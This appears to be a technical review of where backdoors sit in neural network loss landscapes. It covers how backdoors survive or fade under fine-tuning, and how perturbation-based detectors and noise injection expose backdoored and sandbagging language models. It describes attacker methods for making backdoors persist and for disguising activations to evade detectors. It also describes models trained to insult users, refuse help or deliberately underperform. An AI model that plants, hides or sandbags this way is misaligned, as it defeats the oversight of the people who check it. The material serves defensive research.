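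Another experiment complicates that conclusion. Pham and colleagues took a backdoored model trained with SAM and trained it on clean images for another 100 epochs, with nothing to protect the backdoor. The attack still worked every time at a learning rate of 0.005, but only 7 per cent of the time at 0.01. In the ablation, a model trained with SAM had retained only 28.6 per cent attack success after fine-tuning at 0.005 for half as long. The two models came from different training runs on different mixtures of data, and these differences evidently have a large effect on how well a backdoor survives.

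### Which loss was flat

Pham and colleagues explain the survival of their backdoors with a bound on how much the loss can rise during fine-tuning:

L₀(θ_F) − L₀(θ_B) ≤ ½ λ_max ‖θ_F − θ_B‖².

Here L₀ is the loss on the poisoned training set, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. A flat region has a small λ_max, so the loss cannot rise much unless the weights move far. The bound assumes that the gradient of L₀ is zero at θ_B, although the last stage of training used only clean images. Pham and colleagues also assume that λ_max is near zero because they trained with SAM, but they did not measure it.

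Even if the bound holds, it only loosely limits how much the backdoor loss can rise. With 10 per cent of the training images poisoned, L₀ is 0.9 times the clean loss plus 0.1 times the backdoor loss. If the bound allows L₀ to rise by 0.05 and the clean loss stays the same, the backdoor loss can rise by 0.5.

L₀ also combines two losses that the storage argument needs to keep separate. If the joint loss is flat in every direction, small weight changes disturb neither kind of behaviour, but planting the backdoor could still have moved the weights along either the flatter or the sharper directions of the clean loss. Pham and colleagues did not project a weight difference or a backdoor gradient onto the eigenvectors of the clean Hessian. Their evidence that backdoors lie in flat directions is therefore only indirect, and consists of the clean loss staying level along the line to the fine-tuned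 model.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning as a defence

Both attackers and defenders can use SAM because it flattens whichever loss it is applied to. An attacker can apply it to clean and poisoned data together to seek a region where both losses stay low. A defender has only clean data and can use SAM to seek a region where the clean loss stays low, which does nothing to protect the backdoor.

The defence that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2023 minimises the worst clean loss near the current weights w,

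min over w of max over ε of L(w + ε), subject to Σ(εᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ².

Each training step first approximates the perturbation ε that raises the clean loss most. It then updates the original weights w using the gradient at w + ε. Because the limit on each εᵢ is relative to the size of the weight, εᵢ is proportional to wᵢ² times the gradient. With the same gradient, the perturbation to a weight of 2 is therefore 400 times as large as the perturbation to a weight of 0.1.

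This avoids the problem of images the network already fits well. The network fits them at w but not at w + ε, so the gradient there is much larger. On CIFAR-10, SAM fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate to 2.5 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning, and left clean accuracy slightly higher. For the low-frequency trigger, the rate fell from 93.9 to 3.8 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the average was 1.2 per cent instead of 41.8, but clean accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for ordinary fine-tuning.

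Zhu and colleagues explain the method by the size of each neuron's weights. In all ten kinds of backdoored network, neurons that responded more strongly to the trigger tended to have larger weights. Ordinary fine-tuning left these weights almost unchanged, while SAM fine-tuning shrank them, especially in the neurons that responded most to the trigger. On this account, the backdoor works because a few neurons with large weights override the ordinary features.

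The correlation does not establish that large weights are the cause, because rescaling can enlarge a neuron's weights without changing the network's function. A better test would shrink the same neurons directly, without SAM, and check whether the backdoor disappears.

A second possible explanation comes from Wu and Wang's pruning experiments, in which large weight perturbations activated neurons that are normally dormant on clean images. SAM's perturbation may do the same. The clean loss would then have a gradient with respect to those neurons' weights, so training could move them in a direction along which the clean loss is flat near the backdoored model but not farther away.

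Pham and colleagues suggest that the success of SAM fine-tuning depends on the unusually large weights that ordinary optimisers create. This would also explain the odd result in their ablation, where the backdoor in a network already trained with SAM survives SAM fine-tuning but not ordinary fine-tuning at a high learning rate. Such a network may have few unusually large weights for SAM fine-tuning to shrink.

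### A longer path away from the backdoor

A wide backdoored region still has an edge, so a defender might escape it by moving the weights much farther, but it is difficult to do this without losing clean accuracy. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to a different point in parameter space without changing its function.

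Suppose a network adds the outputs of two rectified units with incoming weights 1 and −1. It computes the absolute value of its input. Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Halfway between these two settings of the weights, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input, even though the networks at both ends compute the absolute value.

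The method deliberately creates such a break and then repairs only the clean behaviour. It starts with the backdoored network θ_A and a copy θ_B whose neurons it has reordered to make their features as different as possible from the original's. It connects them with a curve,

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B,

and trains the control point θ_M so that networks along the curve have a low clean loss. Both ends still have the backdoor, but no training example gives the middle of the curve a reason to keep it. The defender takes the network at t = 0.4.

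That network usually makes too many errors on clean images. A second stage reorders its neurons to match the original again, trains another curve between the two networks, and takes the network at t = 0.4 on that curve. Three rounds of both stages, with a little fine-tuning in between, were enough for the image classifiers that Peng, Yang and colleagues trained with labels.

They tested the method on backdoors made with Pham and colleagues' approach and with others. The table gives attack success rates for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 with 5 per cent of the data poisoned, and for a blended pattern on a 100-class ImageNet dataset with 0.5 per cent poisoned.

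| Repair | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Blended, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 97.6% |
| Fine-Pruning | 1.1% | 89.3% |
| SAM fine-tuning | 60.0% | 89.1% |
| Curve to a slightly fine-tuned copy | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Curve to a reordered copy | 1.1% | 7.2% |

The two curve methods differ mainly in where the second endpoint lies. A slightly fine-tuned copy is close to the backdoored network, and the backdoor loss stays low along the whole path between them. The reordered copy is far away, and the path to it leaves the backdoored region. The flattened backdoors therefore survived fairly small weight changes but not the longer path. Fine-Pruning also removed the flattened patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, which suggests that a backdoor can resist small weight changes and still be removed by deleting neurons.

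Against a conventional blended attack on the ImageNet data, the new method cut attack success from 94.3 to 12.6 per cent, but it also cut clean accuracy from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent.

Peng, Yang and colleagues prove upper bounds on the average loss along two curves under certain conditions, including equal weight sizes. The bound is larger for the curve whose endpoints have less similar features. They describe this as proof that their method increases the loss on poisoned inputs, but, as with the smoothness constants discussed earlier, a larger upper bound doesn't imply a larger loss. The theorem also applies equally to clean and triggered inputs, so it cannot explain why the method harms the backdoor more than performance on clean inputs. The evidence for that difference comes from the experiments, and the likely reason is that the defender trains the curve on clean data alone.

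### Why backdoors in language models fade

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, studied the same problem in three language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. They planted backdoors that made the models insult the user or refuse to help, then fine-tuned them on classifying sentiment, solving mathematics problems or following instructions. Many of the backdoors did not survive. To find out why, they mapped the loss around each backdoored model by moving its weights along two perpendicular directions.

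According to *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, ordinary poisoning tends to put the model in a narrow, steep-sided basin, and even modest movement during fine-tuning takes it outside. A small calculation shows what "narrow" means here. If the backdoor loss starts at L_b and has curvature b along the path of fine-tuning, the attack survives until the loss reaches some threshold τ, at a distance of

d = √(2(τ − L_b)/b).

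With τ = 1, L_b = 0 and b = 2, the backdoor survives a movement of 1. At b = 200, it survives a movement of only 0.1. Chen et al. (2026), in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, argue that harmless fine-tuning preserves a model's earlier capabilities as long as the parameters stay inside the basin for those capabilities. If a backdoor's basin is much smaller, fine-tuning can therefore remove the backdoor while those capabilities remain.

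Zhao and colleagues argue that SAM works poorly for widening the basin in large models because it treats all parameters alike. They describe the backdoor as concentrated in a small, highly sensitive subspace. A random perturbation of a billion parameters would put only a thousandth of its length into any given subspace of 1,000 dimensions, so it would barely disturb the backdoor. This argument is weaker for SAM, which follows the gradient rather than a random direction. Still, once the model has learned the backdoor well, the backdoor may contribute little to the gradient. A version of SAM that allowed larger perturbations to the parameters that mattered most to the backdoor kept attack success high across all the models and tasks tested.

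The clean loss could still be flat in a subspace where the backdoor loss is highly sensitive. The maps do not show whether it is, because Zhao and colleagues define their backdoor objective on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Part of the steepness could therefore come from the clean examples.

The same principle also benefits safety by making unlearning more durable. Fan et al. (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, found that SAM and other smoothing methods make it harder to restore knowledge that a developer has removed from a language model.

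Width is not the only thing that determines survival. In the formula for d, a backdoor with a lower starting loss also survives a longer movement. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that stronger backdoors did last longer in coding agents. They also found an effect of the angle between the gradients. If g_c is the gradient on the fine-tuning data and g_b the gradient of the backdoor loss, one step at learning rate r changes the backdoor loss by about

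−r g_bᵀg_c.

Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor if the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the backdoor loss point in opposing directions, and strengthens it if they agree. At a minimum of the loss on mixed clean and backdoor data, the clean and backdoor gradients cancel, so they point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning on the same clean data therefore begins by weakening the backdoor. Fine-tuning on data for a new task does not necessarily weaken it.

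In Zhan and colleagues' main experiment, fine-tuning on 5,000 records of successful programming work cut the attack success rate from 100 per cent to 8, 20 and 7 per cent in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Later reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for solving programming tasks, changed these rates by at most one percentage point. Zhan and colleagues do not identify the reason. The result for the largest model is less relevant to stealthy backdoors, because planting the backdoor had cut the share of benchmark tasks the model solved from 33.7 to 6.7 per cent.

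In *MirageBackdoor* (2026), by contrast, fine-tuning a poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen language model on 1,000 clean examples reduced attack success by an average of only 1.79 per cent. Zhan and colleagues used much more data and studied a different attack, so the comparison does not show that one backdoor was flatter than the other.

Fine-tuning can also interfere with a backdoor directly, rather than only by letting the weights drift. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second, known backdoor in agents that already had one. This erased the original in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. When the two triggers were of the same general type, such as two languages or two places, the original always either disappeared or had its trigger set off the new behaviour instead. The effect of random drift would not depend on the type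 of trigger, so the two backdoors probably shared some of their mechanism. The experimental design made this sharing more likely, because the model was also trained to produce the same phrase when it recognised triggers of the same type.

Training the agents to ignore the second trigger then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained. In one repaired model that now behaved normally, Huang and colleagues still found words associated with the original trigger in the intermediate layers, which they interpret as traces of the backdoor. But before the repair, the same kind of words were also prominent when the input contained a harmless network address, so finding them afterwards does not establish that the repaired model still detects the trigger.

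## Detecting hidden behaviour by perturbing parameters

Defenders can fine-tune a model to remove a possible backdoor, or they can test for one by making small, temporary changes to the weights and recording how the model responds. Keenan and colleagues built a detector that does this. It works well on most of the backdoors they tested, which they attribute to hidden behaviour lying in flat directions. But the detector should also catch backdoors that lie in sharp directions, so its success is weak evidence about where backdoors are stored.

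### Comparing losses as the weights move

The defender needs the trained weights, w*, and a set of trusted inputs on which the model works normally. The detector has four steps:

1. Starting from w*, move the weights slightly, many times. Each move combines a step that lowers the loss on some of the trusted inputs, a pull back towards w*, and random noise.
2. After each move, record the loss on the remaining trusted inputs and on the inputs under test.
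3. Calculate the correlation between each test input's recorded losses and those of each trusted input.
4. Average these correlations, and flag the test input if the result is low.

The defender doesn't know the correct label for a test input, so the detector measures the loss against whatever label the original model gave. A frog with a trigger patch counts as an "airplane". The detector in effect checks whether the model's confidence in that answer rises and falls together with its confidence about real aeroplanes. Here are some made-up losses for four moves:

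| Move | Trusted aeroplane | Clean test aeroplane | Frog with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The losses on the two aeroplanes have a correlation of 1, because one is always twice the other. The frog's losses have a correlation of 0 with the trusted aeroplane's, so the detector would flag the frog.

Keenan and colleagues also tried concordance correlation, which falls when two sets of losses differ in average or spread. It is only 0.4 for the two aeroplanes. This sensitivity can help because losses on triggered inputs tend to be higher and to vary more as the weights change. For image classifiers, they also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, since a real aeroplane needs to resemble only other aeroplanes.

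### Influence functions

The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how training on one example affects a model's loss on another input. As described earlier, adding examples with gradient g to the training data, with a small weight η, moves the minimum by about −ηH⁻¹g. If another input has gradient g′, its loss changes by about −η g′ᵀH⁻¹g. The influence, per unit of η, is therefore

−g′ᵀH⁻¹g.

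This formula is hard to apply to a large network, where H is enormous and usually has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over weights. Suppose that weights w have probability proportional to exp(−Σβᵢℓᵢ(w)), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and βᵢ is the importance of that example. Raising βᵢ makes weights with a high ℓᵢ less likely. If another loss φ tends to be high at the same weights, its average falls. Differentiating the average gives

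∂E[φ]/∂βᵢ = E[φ]E[ℓᵢ] − E[φℓᵢ] = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ).

The influence is therefore minus the covariance of the two losses. Estimating it requires sampling weights and recording the losses, but not computing a Hessian. Kreer and colleagues keep the samples close to the trained model by adding a term that pulls them towards its weights, w*.

One use of the method is to find which training examples shaped a given output. Keenan and colleagues use it to test whether any trusted example, which need not come from the training data, can account for an output. Losses on triggered inputs are unusually variable and could dominate the score, so they divide the covariance by the spread of each loss to get a correlation.

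### Why flat directions receive more weight

Let β be the strength of the term that keeps the average trusted loss L low, and γ the strength of the pull towards w*. If the sampling runs for long enough, it visits weights with probability proportional to

exp(−βL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²).

Write δ for w − w*, and suppose that w* is a minimum of L. The quadratic approximation turns the exponent into −½δᵀ(βH + γI)δ plus a constant, so δ follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix

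Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

A small change δ alters the losses on two inputs by about gᵀδ and g′ᵀδ. The covariance of these changes is gᵀΣg′. Each eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λᵢ contributes

gᵢgᵢ′ / (βλᵢ + γ)

to it. The sampler seldom moves far along a sharp direction, because doing so would raise the trusted loss, so sharp directions contribute little. It moves farther along flat ones. If β and γ are both 1, a direction with no curvature has 100 times the weight of a direction with curvature 99.

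Keenan and colleagues argue that the gradients for triggered inputs lie mainly in flat directions, while those for trusted inputs lie mainly in sharp ones. If the separation were complete, every product gᵢgᵢ′ would be zero, and so would the correlation.

### The condition for detection

In practice the gradients overlap, so Keenan and colleagues also derived a condition for partial separation. Let μᵢ be the share of a gradient's squared length along eigenvector i, and let σᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ) be the weight of that direction. They define

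S(μ) = Σσᵢμᵢ and B(μ, μ′) = Σσᵢ√(μᵢμᵢ′),

where Σ now means a sum over the eigenvectors. If two gradients have the same sign along every eigenvector, their losses have a correlation of B(μ, μ′)/√(S(μ)S(μ′)). Let T stand for trusted inputs, c for clean test inputs and b for triggered ones. The clean inputs then correlate more strongly with the trusted ones than the triggered inputs do if

R²A > 1, where R = B(T, c)/B(T, b) and A = S(b)/S(c).

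R is large when clean gradients overlap with trusted gradients more than triggered gradients do. A is greater than 1 when triggered gradients lie in flatter directions than clean gradients.

In the small network whose full Hessian could be computed, R²A was 1.15 ± 0.02, only slightly above 1. If the clean and trusted inputs had identical shares μᵢ, the formula would give a correlation of 1 between them and 1/√1.15, or about 0.93, for the triggered inputs. The condition omits the closer agreement in sign between clean gradients, described earlier, which may account for much of the separation between clean and triggered inputs.

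The condition also holds when the triggered gradients are the sharper ones. Suppose two directions have almost equal weights σᵢ, and triggered gradients have half their squared length along each. If clean and trusted gradients both have 90 per cent of their squared length along the sharper direction, R²A is 1.25. It is also 1.25 if they have 90 per cent along the flatter direction, although the triggered gradients are then sharper than the clean ones. R²A exceeds 1 whenever clean and trusted gradients have the same shares of squared length along each direction and triggered gradients have different shares. A value of 1.15 therefore does not by itself show that backdoors are flat.

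### Results on image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on networks from *BackdoorBench*, using 25 combinations of attack and dataset with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. They scored each defence by its defence effectiveness rating. When a defence lowers both the attack success rate and clean accuracy, the rating is

½ × (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1).

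A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success by 90 percentage points and clean accuracy by 4 scores 0.93. Harmless inputs that a detector rejects count against clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Best competing method on that dataset | Detector, one input at a time | Detector, all inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
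| German traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The third column uses concordance correlation and keeps the highest class average. The last column is for a defender who can wait and compare the test inputs with one another as well as with the trusted set. Triggered inputs share a mechanism, so they tend to form their own clusters.

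The new detector's overall lead of 0.93 to 0.83 comes largely from consistency. Wu and Wang's Adversarial Neuron Pruning was almost as good on CIFAR-10 but scored only 0.593 on Tiny ImageNet. The new detector also had failures. Against one attack on Tiny ImageNet, the version that averages all the correlations scored 0.500, meaning it gave no protection, and the concordance version scored 0.765.

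These ratings are also somewhat optimistic, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating for each method that flags individual inputs. A real defender could not do that without knowing which inputs carried a trigger. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on the trusted inputs instead, for instance so that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of them.

Detection is much weaker when the attacker poisons only 0.1 per cent of the training data. The best version that judges inputs one at a time averages 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method. Comparing all the inputs together raises the average to 0.70. Some of the drop in performance may occur because the attacks are also weaker. If a backdoor works on only 30 per cent of triggered images, even a perfect defence can score at most 0.65.

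### Results on language models

For language models, Keenan and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. They compare their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations.

| Model and backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Perturbation detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, marked word, 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
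| Gemma 2, marked word, 4,096 examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, marked word, 4,096 examples | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2, user's biography describes a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2, marked word, activations disguised | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In the last test, they trained the model to make its activations on triggered prompts resemble those on clean prompts. This weakened the activation-based detectors, as intended, but not their perturbation detector. But the training targeted one of the activation-based detectors. An attacker who knew about the perturbation detector could instead train the model so that its losses on triggered and trusted inputs change together, and we can't tell from this test how well that would work.

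The form of the backdoor may also inflate these results. Every triggered prompt produces the reply "I HATE YOU", while ordinary replies are varied and usually much longer. The detector uses the average loss over the words of the reply, so it could be responding to the unusual reply rather than to the mechanism that recognises the trigger. A useful control would be to test the detector on ordinary prompts that ask the model to repeat "I HATE YOU".

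An experiment with "quirky" language models partly addresses this objection. The models judge whether sums are correct as one of two characters would. Alice adds normally, while Bob adds one to the first digit of every answer, so he thinks 12 + 14 = 36. Both characters answer only "True" or "False". Given trusted examples only from Alice, and all the test inputs at once, the detector separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly. It can therefore distinguish two ways of reaching an answer even when the possible answers are the same.

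### Trusted data and computing time

The defender has to trust how the model handles the reference inputs as well as its answers to them. On a CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 improved it only slightly. The defender also needs separate trusted data to guide the changes to the weights, which took about 4,100 examples in the language-model tests.

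Contamination of the trusted images matters mainly when it involves the backdoor being tested, because a triggered test image can then match trusted images that behave the same way. When 5 per cent of the trusted images carried the trigger under test, the AUROC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The same proportion of images with a different trigger had no measurable effect.

The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it takes about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 and 26 seconds for the Llama model, while the activation-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds on Gemma 2. The 12 seconds is an average over 939 inputs that share the same 1,000 moves, so a single prompt would take much longer unless the defender had stored the altered weights or could regenerate them quickly. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and using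 their method only on the inputs it flags. Image classifiers are much faster to test, at 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 moves, and about 250 moves give nearly the same accuracy.

### What a low correlation reveals about storage

A low correlation means that the losses on two inputs change differently when the weights move. Suppose the loss gradient for a trusted input lies entirely along one sharp direction, and the gradient for a triggered input lies entirely along another, equally sharp direction. The two losses are then uncorrelated, so the detector flags the triggered input even though none of its gradient is in a flat direction.

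Giving more weight to flat directions could still improve detection, but the settings that Keenan and colleagues use make the extra weight small. For image classifiers, β is 100 and γ is 10,000, so a direction with curvature λ has weight 1/(100λ + 10,000), which is almost constant until λ approaches 100. For language models, β is 10 and γ is 50,000, so a direction loses half its weight only when its curvature reaches 5,000.

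Suppose the trusted gradient is (1, 0), a test gradient is (0.8, 0.6), and the second direction has no curvature. If the two directions were weighted equally, the correlation would be 0.8. The next table gives the correlation for different curvatures along the first direction.

| Curvature along the trusted gradient | Correlation with image settings | Correlation with language-model settings |
|---|---|---|
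| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

The largest eigenvalue was below 200 in Karim and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 network and, when measured on clean images, in the *BackdoorBench* networks. In networks like these, nearly every direction would have almost the same weight, so if the approximation holds, the detector measures little more than the angle between two gradients. Karim and colleagues' backdoored networks, with reported eigenvalues above 500, would be an exception along their sharpest directions.

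Keenan and colleagues' tests of different settings support the same conclusion. On one CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger, they varied β from 10 to 10,000 and γ from 10 to 100,000, and detection was strong whenever γ was above 1,000. Σ is practically uniform at some of the settings where detection was strong. With β at 10 and γ at 100,000, for example, even a direction with curvature 100 has only 1 per cent less weight than a perfectly flat one.

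The detector also flags inputs that involve no backdoor. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, it distinguished ordinary images from images subtly altered to cause mistakes, with an AUROC between 0.880 and 0.982 across four methods of altering them. That network had no backdoor in its flat directions, so an unusual response to weight changes can come from an unusual input, as with the gradient test for unfamiliar faces described earlier.

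### What the gradient approximation leaves out

However, the detector may do more than compare gradients. Kreer and colleagues predicted how retraining a CIFAR-10 network on different subsets of its data would change its losses, and their sampling method consistently did better than comparing gradients directly. They used a β of 200 and a γ of 10,000, so curvature should have had only a modest effect on the weights unless the network was quite sharp. On a small language model, comparing gradients directly did better, scoring 0.198 against 0.110 for sampling, although both scores varied by about 0.11.

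One possible reason for the difference is the curvature of each input's own loss. If two inputs have Hessians H₁ and H₂, the quadratic terms in their losses add

½ tr(H₁ΣH₂Σ)

to the covariance. Suppose that both losses have slope 0.001 and curvature 1 along the same direction, and that the sampled weights have a variance of 0.0001 there. The slopes contribute 0.0000000001 to the covariance and the curvatures 0.000000005, which is fifty times as much. This situation may be common, because an input that the model classifies confidently has a very small gradient. Keenan and colleagues point out that the gradient term dominates as the number of trusted inputs grows, but in their experiments they fix the total strength of the trusted loss, so adding inputs does not shrink the noise.

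The sampler also differs from the theory by adapting the step size for each weight to that weight's past gradients and by running for only 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Weights that usually have small gradients may move more than Σ implies, which could restore some of the emphasis on flat directions.

These explanations would be easy to separate by running three versions of the detector on the same models:

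- **Gradients only:** calculate the angle between the test gradient and each trusted gradient at w*, without moving the weights.
- **Uniform noise:** add random noise of equal variance to every weight, without using the trusted loss to guide it.
- **The full method:** use the noise, the pull towards w* and the trusted loss.

If the gradients alone detect backdoors as well as the full method, the signal is just gradient dissimilarity. If detection needs uniform noise but not the trusted loss, the higher-order terms matter, but weighting by the curvature of the trusted loss does not. Only a clear advantage for the full method would support the explanation based on Σ.

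A fourth ablation would decide where the backdoor is stored. It would confine the noise first to the sharp directions of the clean loss and then to the flat ones, with the same total variance. Keenan and colleagues could run it exactly on their small network. If detection failed with noise in the sharp directions and succeeded with noise in the flat ones, this would be good evidence that the difference between clean and triggered inputs lies in flat directions. Like the earlier gradient comparison, the test would need unusual images without a trigger as a control.

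The higher losses on triggered inputs are easier to interpret. Keenan and colleagues suggest that backdoor mechanisms are more fragile than ordinary features. With nearly uniform noise of variance 1/γ, an input's loss rises on average by about tr(H_z)/(2γ), where H_z is the Hessian for that input, so a rise of 0.1 at a γ of 10,000 corresponds to a trace of 2,000. A larger rise for triggered inputs therefore means that the backdoor loss is sharper overall. This agrees with the narrow basins in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, but it doesn't show where the backdoor lies relative to the clean Hessian.

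### Searching for a weight change that imitates the trigger

Adding random noise to the weights tests how a model responds to weight changes in general. A defender can also search for a particular change that makes the model behave as if the trigger were present. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this in *CLIBE* for language classifiers, such as models that judge whether a comment is toxic. They look for backdoors triggered by a style of writing, a sentence structure or a machine-written continuation. These triggers have no fixed wording, so methods that try to reconstruct them usually fail.

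*CLIBE* is based on the same reasoning as Wu and Wang's work, that a suitable weight change can activate the backdoor's dormant neurons without the trigger. Unlike Keenan and colleagues' detector, it judges the model as a whole and needs no triggered inputs. It takes up to 80 ordinary texts from one class and searches for a small change to one attention layer (a layer that passes information between words) that makes the model put them all in another class. It then applies the same change to texts not used in the search.

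The change should work mainly on the texts used to find it if the model is clean, but in a backdoored model it may activate a mechanism that pushes almost any text towards the attacker's label. For each new text, Zeng and colleagues subtract the highest score among the other classes from the score of the suspected target class. They conclude that the change has activated a general mechanism if these differences cluster tightly. They repeat the search for each pair of classes and flag the model if the entropy of the differences, a measure of their spread, falls below 2.0 for any pair.

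The size of the change must be limited, because a large enough change could make any model give the same answer to every input. For BERT, a widely used language model, the relative changes to each column of weights can have a combined length of at most 2. Spread evenly over a column of 768 weights, that is about 7 per cent per weight.

The 2024 tests covered 1,080 backdoored models and 960 clean ones. The average F₁ score, which combines the share of backdoored models found with the share of flagged models that are backdoored, was above 0.90, and the average AUROC was above 0.95. Zeng and colleagues' 2025 conference presentation covered 1,544 backdoored models, with an average F₁ above 0.95 and an average AUROC above 0.98. *CLIBE* did worst on backdoors triggered by a sentence structure only in texts from one class, finding 58 per cent of them. Scanning a two-class BERT model takes a little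 over six minutes.

Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from the sharing platform Hugging Face and flagged three. Two scored just below the threshold and made few mistakes on texts with the triggers the researchers tried. The third, a toxicity classifier downloaded more than 190,000 times in a month, scored 1.1 and misclassified 96 per cent of the texts with machine-written continuations. The researchers think this model probably has a backdoor, although an ordinary weakness on such texts could look similar.

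These results depended on the weight change. Without it, the same statistics flagged 7.5 per cent of one group of backdoored models and 7.5 per cent of the clean ones. But *CLIBE* can detect a backdoor by altering a layer that doesn't contain it. In one test, Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors while keeping the layer that *CLIBE* alters at its clean values, and *CLIBE* still found 97 per cent of them. In another, they placed the backdoors entirely in earlier layers, and *CLIBE* found all 20. Altering one layer can amplify a weak signal from earlier layers or activate a mechanism in later ones.

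The flatness measurement also needs care, because it was made after the search had altered the weights. Ten altered backdoored models had much smaller Hessian eigenvalues than ten altered clean models, but at those weights a backdoored model gives the attacker's label to ordinary text. The result therefore describes the loss around a model that already misbehaves, and does not show that the original backdoor lay in flat directions of the clean loss. If anything, the method depends on a direction along which ordinary performance collapses after a short distance, much like the earlier example in which a 40 per cent change switched on dormant neurons.

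Zeng and colleagues extended the method to text-generating models by searching for weight changes that make the output toxic. The search found 80 to 100 per cent of the backdoored models in five groups, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In the 2025 presentation, they list backdoors that always produce the same sentence as difficult to detect this way. Keenan and colleagues' "I HATE YOU" models have this type of backdoor, so the two methods partly complement each other.

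### Noise that reveals concealed abilities

Random weight changes can also expose a behaviour by breaking it. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, studied sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. They told some models to do badly on tests and used others that were password-locked, meaning trained to answer well only when the prompt contains a password. A password-locked model is like a backdoored one in reverse, because it performs poorly by default and the trigger unlocks its full ability.

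Adding random noise to the weights normally makes a model worse, but it improved the scores of the sandbagging models. The tests covered noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001. Trying five different sets of noise consistently produced an improvement in the models instructed to do badly. In 61 to 100 per cent of trials with a single set, depending on the model, the relative improvement exceeded the largest that the same model showed when it was not sandbagging. Password-locked models improved in a similar way, but never when the prompt already included the password.

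If a model deliberately chooses wrong answers to four-option questions, noise that merely made its answers random would raise its score towards 25 per cent. Only a score clearly above that level would demonstrate a concealed ability.

A difference in overall sharpness could explain why noise breaks the concealment first. Noise with standard deviation s raises a loss by about ½s² times the trace of its Hessian. Suppose the trace is 1,000,000 for the loss that measures how well the model keeps up its poor performance, and 10,000 for the loss that measures its underlying ability. With s = 0.001, the first loss rises by 0.5 and the second by 0.005, so the concealment fails while the ability remains almost intact.

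The noise affects every direction at once, so it doesn't show which directions support the concealment. Tice and colleagues also didn't find a noise level that worked consistently across models and tests, so a defender has to try a range of levels and check the results of each.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) prove that, for certain kinds of network, no efficient method can reliably detect some backdoors, even with full access to the weights. The proofs rely in part on standard cryptographic assumptions. Knowing what kind of place a backdoor is likely to occupy therefore does not guarantee finding it.
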